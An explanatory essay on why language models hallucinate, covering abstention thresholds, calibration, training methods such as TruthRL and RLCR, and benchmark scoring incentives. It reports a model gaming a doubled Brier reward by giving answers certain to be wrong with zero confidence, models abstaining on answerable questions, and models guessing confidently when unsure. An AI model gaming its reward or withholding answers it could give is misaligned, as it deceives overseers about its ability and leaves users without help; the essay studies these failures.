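Attention layers combine information from different parts of the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues changed only the attention layers, the model kept the old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. With self-distillation, it learned the new facts and kept the old ones. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then for the rest of training penalized the model when its output probabilities differed from the copy's.

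They considered three explanations for the damage. The first is that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. If so, the damage should be similar whatever the new facts are about. The second is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts, in which case the damage should grow with the number of new facts. The third is that new facts interfere with similar ones the model already stores.

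To choose between the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random codes for names. One realistic name was "Bergadena", which the model learned was in Greece. Facts with realistic names caused more damage as their number increased, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts with codes caused almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. This favors interference over the other two explanations, at least for this kind of training.

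The same problem appears with less artificial data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 instruction-following examples, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. With self-distillation, accuracy fell only 1.7 points, and the model followed instructions slightly better.

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't require such errors, because the model had learned the facts from its training data. A developer who adds missing facts may therefore reduce the errors that the bound does require but add errors on facts the model had already learned.

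### Errors about well-known facts

Kalai and Vempala's reasoning about references probably also applies to the title of Kalai's dissertation. Several web pages are likely to mention it, so the bound probably doesn't require a chatbot to get it wrong. OpenAI observes that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that people mention often, such as the title of Einstein's dissertation. Facts that appear only a handful of times are also in the training data, but a model may not have stored them reliably.

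A model sometimes has enough information to identify references it has invented. Miao and Kearns mention earlier work in which follow-up questions exposed made-up citations by producing inconsistent answers. For instance, a model asked repeatedly who wrote an invented book may name different authors. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between this ability and their theory, because a program that imitates text can produce a statement that it would judge doubtful if asked. But the ability does mean that some invented references are avoidable without adding titles to the training data.

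A model can also know the relevant facts and fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models took a shortcut to a wrong answer, although their answers to separate questions showed that they knew what they needed. An example in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* may have a similar cause. OpenAI asked GPT-4 for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley over the correct option, Perkins. To rule out Presley, it needed to know only that his father was not an actor, and it probably knew this because Presley's life is so well documented.

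## Can a model avoid false answers by abstaining?

A model can avoid false answers by abstaining, but it also withholds some right ones, so whether it should answer a question depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability q of being right, its average score for answering is

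q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when

q > L/(1 + L).

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in pattern recognition in 1970. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (L = 1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. If wrong answers lose no points, as on most benchmarks, the model should guess even when it is very unsure.

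The rule depends on q being accurate. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 80%, it will answer many questions that a 75% threshold should exclude.

Some models already abstain in roughly this way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence, measured from the probabilities of GPT-4o's answers, was the best predictor of whether it abstained. Although the instructions mentioned no threshold, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. By Chow's rule, 77% is the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over three times the reward for a right one.

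### One hundred questions

On a test of 100 questions, a model whose confidence is accurate might be 95% confident in 40 of its answers, 60% confident in another 30 and 10% confident in the last 30.

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The model can answer everything, or only those questions on which its confidence is above a threshold.

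| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Errors among answers | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59 | 41 | 0 | 41% | 18 | −64 |
| 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 20% | 42 | 14 |
| 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 5% | 36 | 32 |

A threshold of 50% is a good tradeoff because it removes 27 wrong answers and only 3 right ones. Raising it to 75% removes 12 more wrong answers but also 18 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are very harmful.

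The model's confidence calibration is the same in all three rows because the model would be right on 60% of the middle group whether or not it gave those answers. Abstention can therefore remove most of the falsehoods without making the model's confidence more accurate. But generative calibration gets worse if the source of the training text would have answered these questions.

### Sliding along the curve and shifting it

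Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. In the example, risk is 41% at full coverage, 20% at 70% coverage and 5% at 40% coverage. Changing the threshold only moves the model along this curve.

A model can give fewer wrong answers for the same number of right ones if it learns to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose the model learns to split the middle 30 questions into 20 on which it is 90% likely to be right and 10 on which it is certain to be wrong. It has learned no new facts, and would still get 59 right if it answered everything. But with a threshold of 75%, it now answers 60 questions and gets 56 right and 4 wrong. Before, it gave 14 wrong answers to get 56 right.

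The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, AUROC rises from 0.89 to 0.94 when the model splits the middle group.

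A calibrated model's confidence scores don't necessarily separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 59% of questions right and reports 59% confidence on every one is like a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it abstains on 60 of 100 questions at random, it will give about 24 right answers instead of 59, and 41% of its answers will still be wrong. Halving every confidence score ruins a good model's calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

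### How much real models would have to give up

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published studies of factual questions and finds that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. For example, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini about 0.7 when writing biographies.

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers a well-calibrated model would lose by abstaining. If the model is wrong 25% of the time and abstains until only 5% of its answers are wrong, the loss depends on its AUROC, a measure of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

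| AUROC | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

The exact losses depend on how the simulation distributes confidence, and many of the models in the review are old. Still, even with a seemingly good AUROC, abstaining can mean withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly, and that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts.

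Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer with an honest expression of doubt. In the example of 100 questions, the model could answer them all, getting 59 right, and mark the 60 answers it is less sure of as doubtful. Those 60 would include 39 of the 41 falsehoods. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so they wouldn't count a falsehood with a suitable warning as one. A user would still see the falsehood, though, and have to decide what to do with it.

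### Teaching "I don't know" by example

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an early method for teaching models to abstain. The researchers first had a model answer every question in a training set. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A second version sorted the questions without an answer key. The researchers asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure.

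Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when the right answers come first. On general-knowledge questions from subjects outside the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit didn't always transfer to new subjects. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so AUROC is a more direct measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

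Researchers have since used stricter versions of R-Tuning that replace the answer with "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question and made this replacement if all of them were wrong. They compared this version with several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult.

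| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Examples with correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Examples that include "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reward that treats "I don't know" as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Reward that treats "I don't know" as neutral (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

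Compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, R-Tuning abstained selectively, removing a fifth of the right answers and over half of the wrong ones. Compared with the original model, its abstentions look random, because it removed more than a third of both the right and the wrong answers, and the remaining answers were no more reliable. The two comparisons differ because fine-tuning only on correct answers also made the model lose many right answers. Much of this loss therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts can disrupt a model's knowledge of familiar ones.

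### Paying for abstention

TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule with L = 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose none of the replies to a difficult question is right, but some are "I don't know". If "I don't know" scores −1, like a wrong answer, all the replies score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If it scores 0, it is above the group's average and becomes more likely. When the group includes a right answer, that answer scores higher than "I don't know", and Wei and colleagues found that abstention became less common in such groups as training went on.

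The last two rows of the table show the effect of changing only the reward. The model's right answers fell by 5.7 points and its wrong answers by 42.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost more of its right answers, about a third (28.6% to 18.6%), while its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

Even so, the models didn't follow Chow's rule exactly. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, 8.2% of Llama's replies were right and 16.0% were wrong. If it had answered only when it was more than 50% likely to be right, most of its answers would have been right.

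Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and c, a value between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when q, the probability of a right answer, is above c. With c = 0.4 and a standard training method, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set.

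The reward was reasonable, but the model got stuck. Early in training, it solves few problems, so abstaining pays better than trying. Once it almost always abstains, its samples contain almost no right answers for training to reinforce, and the pressure to change shrinks toward zero. Arora and colleagues therefore maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of a right answer) + c × log(probability of not giving a wrong answer).

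The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers become rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. With this objective, the same model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

They also trained a single Qwen3-4B-Base model for several values of c, adding an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" to indicate which value applied. On the AIME mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% with the boldest instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

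Few results on factual questions come close to this. One likely reason is that working through a mathematics problem gives a model more evidence about whether it will succeed than trying to recall a fact such as a birthday, which involves no working to check. In Arora and colleagues' examples, the model abstained after finding a mistake in its working or failing to recall a technique it needed.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

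Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, developers can train it to state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is

1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong.

The squared terms are the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

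Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared this model with one rewarded only for right answers. For the second model, they used two measures of confidence: the confidence it stated and the probability it assigned to the words of its answer.

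| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | AUROC on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On the original task, RLCR nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. Calibration was the main improvement there, since the ordinary model's word probabilities, though badly calibrated, separated right from wrong answers slightly better. On the six other tests, RLCR did improve separation. Its calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training but still large. The model also sometimes had high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be right.

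Small changes to such a reward can make models stop trying to answer correctly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested a version in which the Brier terms count double. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its average reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. The model can instead get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

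Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to do this selectively. On a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs, its accuracy with the doubled penalty was 53% on easy questions, 23% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63%, 42% and 21% with a reward for correctness alone. Some of its replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty had in effect created an unintended 50% threshold, which led to false abstention. On one mathematics dataset, accuracy fell to almost zero. With the reward that Damani and colleagues use, accuracy on the questions with missing paragraphs stayed close to that of ordinary training.

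The RLCR reward is closely related to Chow's rule. For a threshold t, a score of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is c − c²/2 when its answer is right and −c²/2 when it is wrong, exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every possible penalty at once.

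### Does the skill transfer to facts?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics alone, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, while its accuracy stayed at about 6%. Learning to separate right from wrong answers in mathematics therefore helped the model do so on obscure facts, even though it knew no more of them. GPT-5 scored higher on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.838 and an accuracy of 44%.

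The practical benefit was limited. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the small model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54% of questions. On the other 46%, it gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one. It could answer only 6% of all questions correctly, so it must have given false answers to at least 40%. Its confidence was still far too high for unfamiliar facts. A much higher threshold would have removed more false answers, but the model had few right answers to give.

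### Letting the user choose the threshold

A doctor and a novelist might want the same model to abstain at different levels of confidence. Wu and colleagues put the confidence threshold in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match during training, but the model behaved almost identically whatever the threshold.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the sampled replies to a question are wrong and half are abstentions. If the threshold is 50%, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, and subtracting the average gives −0.5 and +0.5. If the threshold is 90%, the rewards are −9 and 0, which become −4.5 and +4.5. GRPO then divides the first pair by its standard deviation of 0.5 and the second by 4.5.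 Both pairs become −1 and +1, so the severe penalty has no more effect than the mild one.

He et al. left out the division. Severe penalties could then dominate training, so they also scaled down all the rewards for high thresholds, more strongly as training went on. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a model based on Qwen3-4B-Base went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

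The new method mainly improved control over coverage. For a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, its risk–coverage curve was about the same as RLCR's, but the method could reach lower coverage and therefore lower risk.

The larger model could answer only about 8% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, which tests obscure facts. The accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, the same shortfall as for a model trained only for correctness. He and colleagues explain that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves fewer answerable questions for the threshold to pick out.

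### Questions that nobody could answer

A user says a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model can't work out the dose without the weight, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* tests whether models abstain from unanswerable questions like this, using more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information, while others rest on a false premise, concern something unknown or have answers that depend on opinion. The datasets also include answerable questions, to detect needless abstention. A language model judges whether each reply is an abstention, and in a check it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

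The benchmark tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion, so the ability to recognize an unanswerable question doesn't simply come with more knowledge.

Training two models to reason made them worse at abstaining. DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for it, on average, than the original models. Their abstention declined even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy. Often, the models made up information missing from a question and then answered it. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, made its answers more accurate but left its abstention the same or worse.

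A separate comparison suggests that the reward is the cause. Tülu 3's developers released a version of their models after each stage of post-training. Training on examples and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except when the question lacked context. Reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers then reduced abstention. The tested models are old, so we can't infer much about current models from their scores, but these before-and-after comparisons are still good evidence about the training methods.

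The models had often noticed the problem. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. This leaves room for improvement without better separation. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention. (Researchers have also tried changing a model's internal components directly.)

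Reasoning training doesn't have to suppress abstention if the model is rewarded for abstaining. Arora and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, then tested it on AbstentionBench. They used the F1 score, which is high when a model abstains on most of the questions it should and on few others. The score rose from 0.472 with one of the bolder instructions to 0.677 with the most cautious. A version of the same model that its developers had trained as a general assistant scored 0.590.

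## Why do trained models still guess, and how often?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context, although developers know how to train models to do both.

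Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to benchmarks. Developers use benchmark results to choose data, training methods and which models to release, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### Guessing beats abstaining

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the question. There are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has some chance of earning the point, which makes it a better reply than "I don't know," which always scores zero.

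OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. A guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always names a date gets about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and an accuracy ranking puts it above a model that abstains every time. If developers keep whichever version scores higher, they will tend to keep the one that guesses, even if nobody set out to teach it to guess.

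Kalai and colleagues showed the effect in two of OpenAI's small models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. They asked each model the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first on their own and then with a note saying that only right answers would earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
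| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly and differed mainly in how readily they abstained.

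The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered. It had been declining questions it was more likely to get wrong, but plain accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

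### Ten popular benchmarks

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards, covering ten benchmarks in total, to find out how common this kind of scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are single benchmarks with their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
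|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | none |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | mathematics problems | none |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | reasoning problems | none |
| IFEval | writing that follows detailed instructions | none intended |
| SWE-bench | fixing problems in software | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in dozens of fields | none |
| WildBench | replies to real users' messages | a little |

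Even WildBench may reward guessing. An AI judge rates each reply on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

Several of these benchmarks barely test factual recall. A model asked to write a summary without commas, as in one IFEval task, has no reason to abstain. The survey matters for factual questions only if the habit of always attempting an answer spreads from one kind of task to another. The *AbstentionBench* results suggest that it can, since models trained to reason also became worse at abstaining on questions outside mathematics and science.

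Humanity's Last Exam also reports confidence calibration, but Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. A model that answers every question wrongly has zero calibration error if it reports 0% confidence in each answer. If its answers were all correct, the same reported confidence would give it the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinated.

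Other tests do reward abstention. In BBQ, a test of social bias, many questions don't contain enough information to answer, and for those "I don't know" is the right choice. HELM includes BBQ, but not on its main leaderboard. Some newer benchmarks penalize falsehoods directly. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, developed with the company Harvey, in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

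### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In this method, a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

They tried this on SimpleQA with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for answering once and the second for answering twice. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers can be estimated from the published scores.

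| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The method removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model. GPT-5's rate of right answers, for example, fell by about 7 points, while its rate of wrong answers fell by about 30. But the method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

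The remaining errors include any false answer that a model gives consistently. A model that answers "July 3" for every unknown birthday would pass the check each time. The method also takes more computation, because it requires two answers and a comparison instead of one.

### Putting the scoring rule in the question

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, a method they call an "open rubric". They expressed each penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining. For instance, 75% credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, because under both rules a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

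When the rule gave no credit for abstaining, the last step of the method was different. If the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining.

| Model | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

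Answering twice now helped every model, even on plain accuracy, and also with penalties of 3 and 9. A developer comparing these scores would have a reason to adopt the method.

Stating the rule changed the models' behavior even when they answered only once. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. When the rule called for guessing, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly.

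The models still weren't cautious enough when wrong answers carried large penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, even though they had been told the rule. Always abstaining would have scored zero, so they must have answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold.

This experiment shows which models a scoring rule favors, but not how much benchmarks have influenced how released models were trained. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The *TruthRL* experiments give more direct evidence about incentives during training, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stopped abstaining entirely when trained with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

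### Everyday questions don't come with penalties

People seldom tell a chatbot how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues concede that benchmarks that don't state a penalty for mistakes are more realistic in this respect. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing the rest of the time.

They suggest that a benchmark could penalize wrong answers more where they do more harm, without stating the penalty in the question, to test whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry. They admit that putting a number on each kind of harm would be difficult. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models give only a ranking, with a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

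Better benchmarks might also leave other incentives to guess in place. Developers often train models on people's preferences between replies, and someone who wants an answer may prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know", especially if they can't tell it's false. AI judges can make the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues mention evidence that such judges sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematics problems.

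The evidence on preference training is mixed. In *AbstentionBench*, preference training mostly improved Tülu 3's abstention, although an AI judge rather than people had rated the replies. In other studies, preference optimization made models' confidence less reliable, which would make it a worse guide to when they should abstain.

Scoring answers as right, wrong or missing also leaves no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1912". A benchmark that counts this as an ordinary answer doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt, and one that counts it as an abstention ignores whether the guess was right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't handle such replies.

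### Rates in late 2026

The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures what models can recall without looking anything up. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, all but three of the models they tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top accuracy of 57% (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and a lowest hallucination rate of 17% (xAI's Grok 4.20). By autumn, the top accuracy was 68% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1) and the lowest hallucination rate was 4% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon).

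The rise in accuracy is not due to easier questions, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorized test questions probably don't explain the rise either, because the 86 models tested at that point did about equally well on the published questions and the private ones.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, but holds neither record. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use the published figures to calculate how often Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 were wrong. Carbon's values add up to 101% because of rounding.

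| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | about 10% | about 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon on accuracy alone, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

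A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still not know many of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is no higher than 46, the third-best result, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Developers also publish their own test results in reports called system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares it with Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. The newer model abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but it would have scored higher on a benchmark that counted only right answers.

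In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Such errors should be easier to prevent than errors a model makes when it is confident, because the model has some information about its uncertainty.

In an internal test, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and had changed them back by the next day. A company spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, but a variation of that size is nearly as large as Astra's entire rate.

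Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card has "barely any details" about the test and doesn't give the number of questions. Astra did better than Sol in both versions of the figures, so it probably hallucinates less on this test. But without knowing what the questions are or how OpenAI calculates the rate, we can't compare 4.2% with the rates on AA-Omniscience.

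### How much of the difference is trainable?

Claude Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Carbon even though it gets more questions right, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Earlier models differed just as much. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post on arrowtsx.dev, quotes AA-Omniscience results from June that put the hallucination rate at 28% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 86% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5's accuracy was still 57%, it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on at most about 6%.

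Post-training is a more likely cause of this guessing than the size of the largest models, which is the post's explanation. *AbstentionBench* found that size made hardly any difference to abstention. Adding a single instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21% to 77%, which shows how much a model's tendency to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same.

Differences between companies' models are harder to interpret. Carbon may abstain more readily than Fable 5.1 and also be better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Developers can fairly easily change how readily a model answers, but improving its ability to make that distinction is harder.

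How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on which answers it withholds. By default, GPT-5-mini gave up roughly one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided, which is worthwhile for almost any user. For Gemini 3 Pro, answering twice removed only about two wrong answers for every right one. When Mythos 5.1 began to answer questions that Mythos 5 would have declined, the net score hardly changed, so the extra answers were probably right about half the time. Whether a model should give such answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Training can therefore remove the wildest guesses with little loss of right answers, but removing the more plausible ones loses many right answers unless the model also gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

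### What search changes

These benchmarks mostly measure recall, but many assistants can also search the web. If the newsletter with the retired dentist's birthday is online, a model can find the date without having trained on it. It then only has to read the document correctly.

Search can probably remove most errors on short questions with published answers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some models got nearly 100% on SimpleQA. These models were probably using search, because the four models that Kalai and colleagues later tested on default settings got at most 73% right.

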